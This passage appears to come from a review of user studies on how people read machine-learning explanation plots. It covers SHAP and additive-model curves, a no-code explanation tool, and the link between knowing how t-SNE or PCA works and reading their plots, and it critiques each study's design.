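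A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience used the same data and models. About half saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These plots significantly lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable. But they did not significantly change how ready people thought the model was for use, and few in any group voiced suspicion. Overall, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not. Kaur and colleagues saw less of this bias towards readiness among more experienced participants.

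Readers of the additive model's curves answered significantly more questions correctly than readers of SHAP plots, and reported more confidence and less mental effort. But the two groups looked at different models, and interactions in the boosted trees may have made the SHAP plots harder to read, so this doesn't show that SHAP plots are the worse design.

The study is a fairer test of debugging than the experiments with lay people, and its results do not support the idea that experts read the plots reliably. Kaur (2024) cites several other studies in which practitioners or lay users misused or over-trusted such tools. But no group in the 2020 study worked without plots, so it doesn't show whether the plots helped people find more faults. Participants also had an unfamiliar data set and limited time. A developer who has worked with the same data for months would be more likely to wonder about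 a spike at 38.

### Novices and experts in a no-code tool

*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) adds partial dependence plots, permutation importance and Kernel SHAP to DashAI, a program for training models without programming. Ten novices and ten experts tried it. All of them completed the permutation importance task, 90% completed the partial dependence task and 80% completed the Kernel SHAP task. These results show that people can use the tool and give some interpretation of the plots, but not whether they could predict the model's output or notice a fault.

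Novices rated the explanations more positively than experts, who more often found them lacking in detail, but the difference in ratings was not quite significant (p = 0.08). Abarca and colleagues also conclude that explanations improved people's confidence and their sense of how predictable the model was. The study doesn't support this, because every participant saw explanations and there was no earlier measurement to compare with. The trust questionnaire was also rather unreliable, as the researchers acknowledge.

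Many practitioners are also enthusiastic about such tools. When Chatzimparmpas and colleagues asked 27 people with machine-learning experience how visualisation could increase trust in models, most answers to most questions were 4 or 5 out of 5. One respondent worried that people who use pictures to steer a model's training might "fish" for the results they want.

### Knowing the method behind the plot

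Misreadings like the data scientists' could come from trouble reading charts in general or from not knowing how a particular plot was computed. Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Literacy*, separated the two in a test of 44 university students. The students answered questions about scatterplots of wines, made with either t-SNE or principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the directions in which they vary most. Some questions tested knowledge of the method, and others required students to apply it to a plot.

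| Questions | Correct, PCA | Correct, t-SNE |
|---|---|---|
| How the method works | 67.7% | 71.4% |
| What a given plot shows | 57.7% | 56.8% |

The students answered 97.3% of simple questions about scatterplots correctly, so they could read this kind of chart. One harder question tested whether they would mistake the distance between two wines on a t-SNE map for the real difference between the wines.

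Students who knew more about a method read its plots better, with a correlation of 0.65 for PCA and 0.45 for t-SNE. Both correlations are significant, and so is the difference between them (p = 0.027). Xia and colleagues suggest that knowledge matters less for t-SNE because its maps are more intuitive. But the students read t-SNE plots no more accurately than PCA plots. Students who knew more were not faster with either method.

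The knowledge tests had only five questions per method, and the PCA test was not very consistent. Students also took these tests just before the questions about plots, so the tests may have reminded them of the relevant ideas. A correlation can't show that knowing the method made students better at reading the plots, since able or careful students would probably do well on both parts. To test this, researchers could teach the method to a random half of the participants and compare how well the two halves read the same plots.
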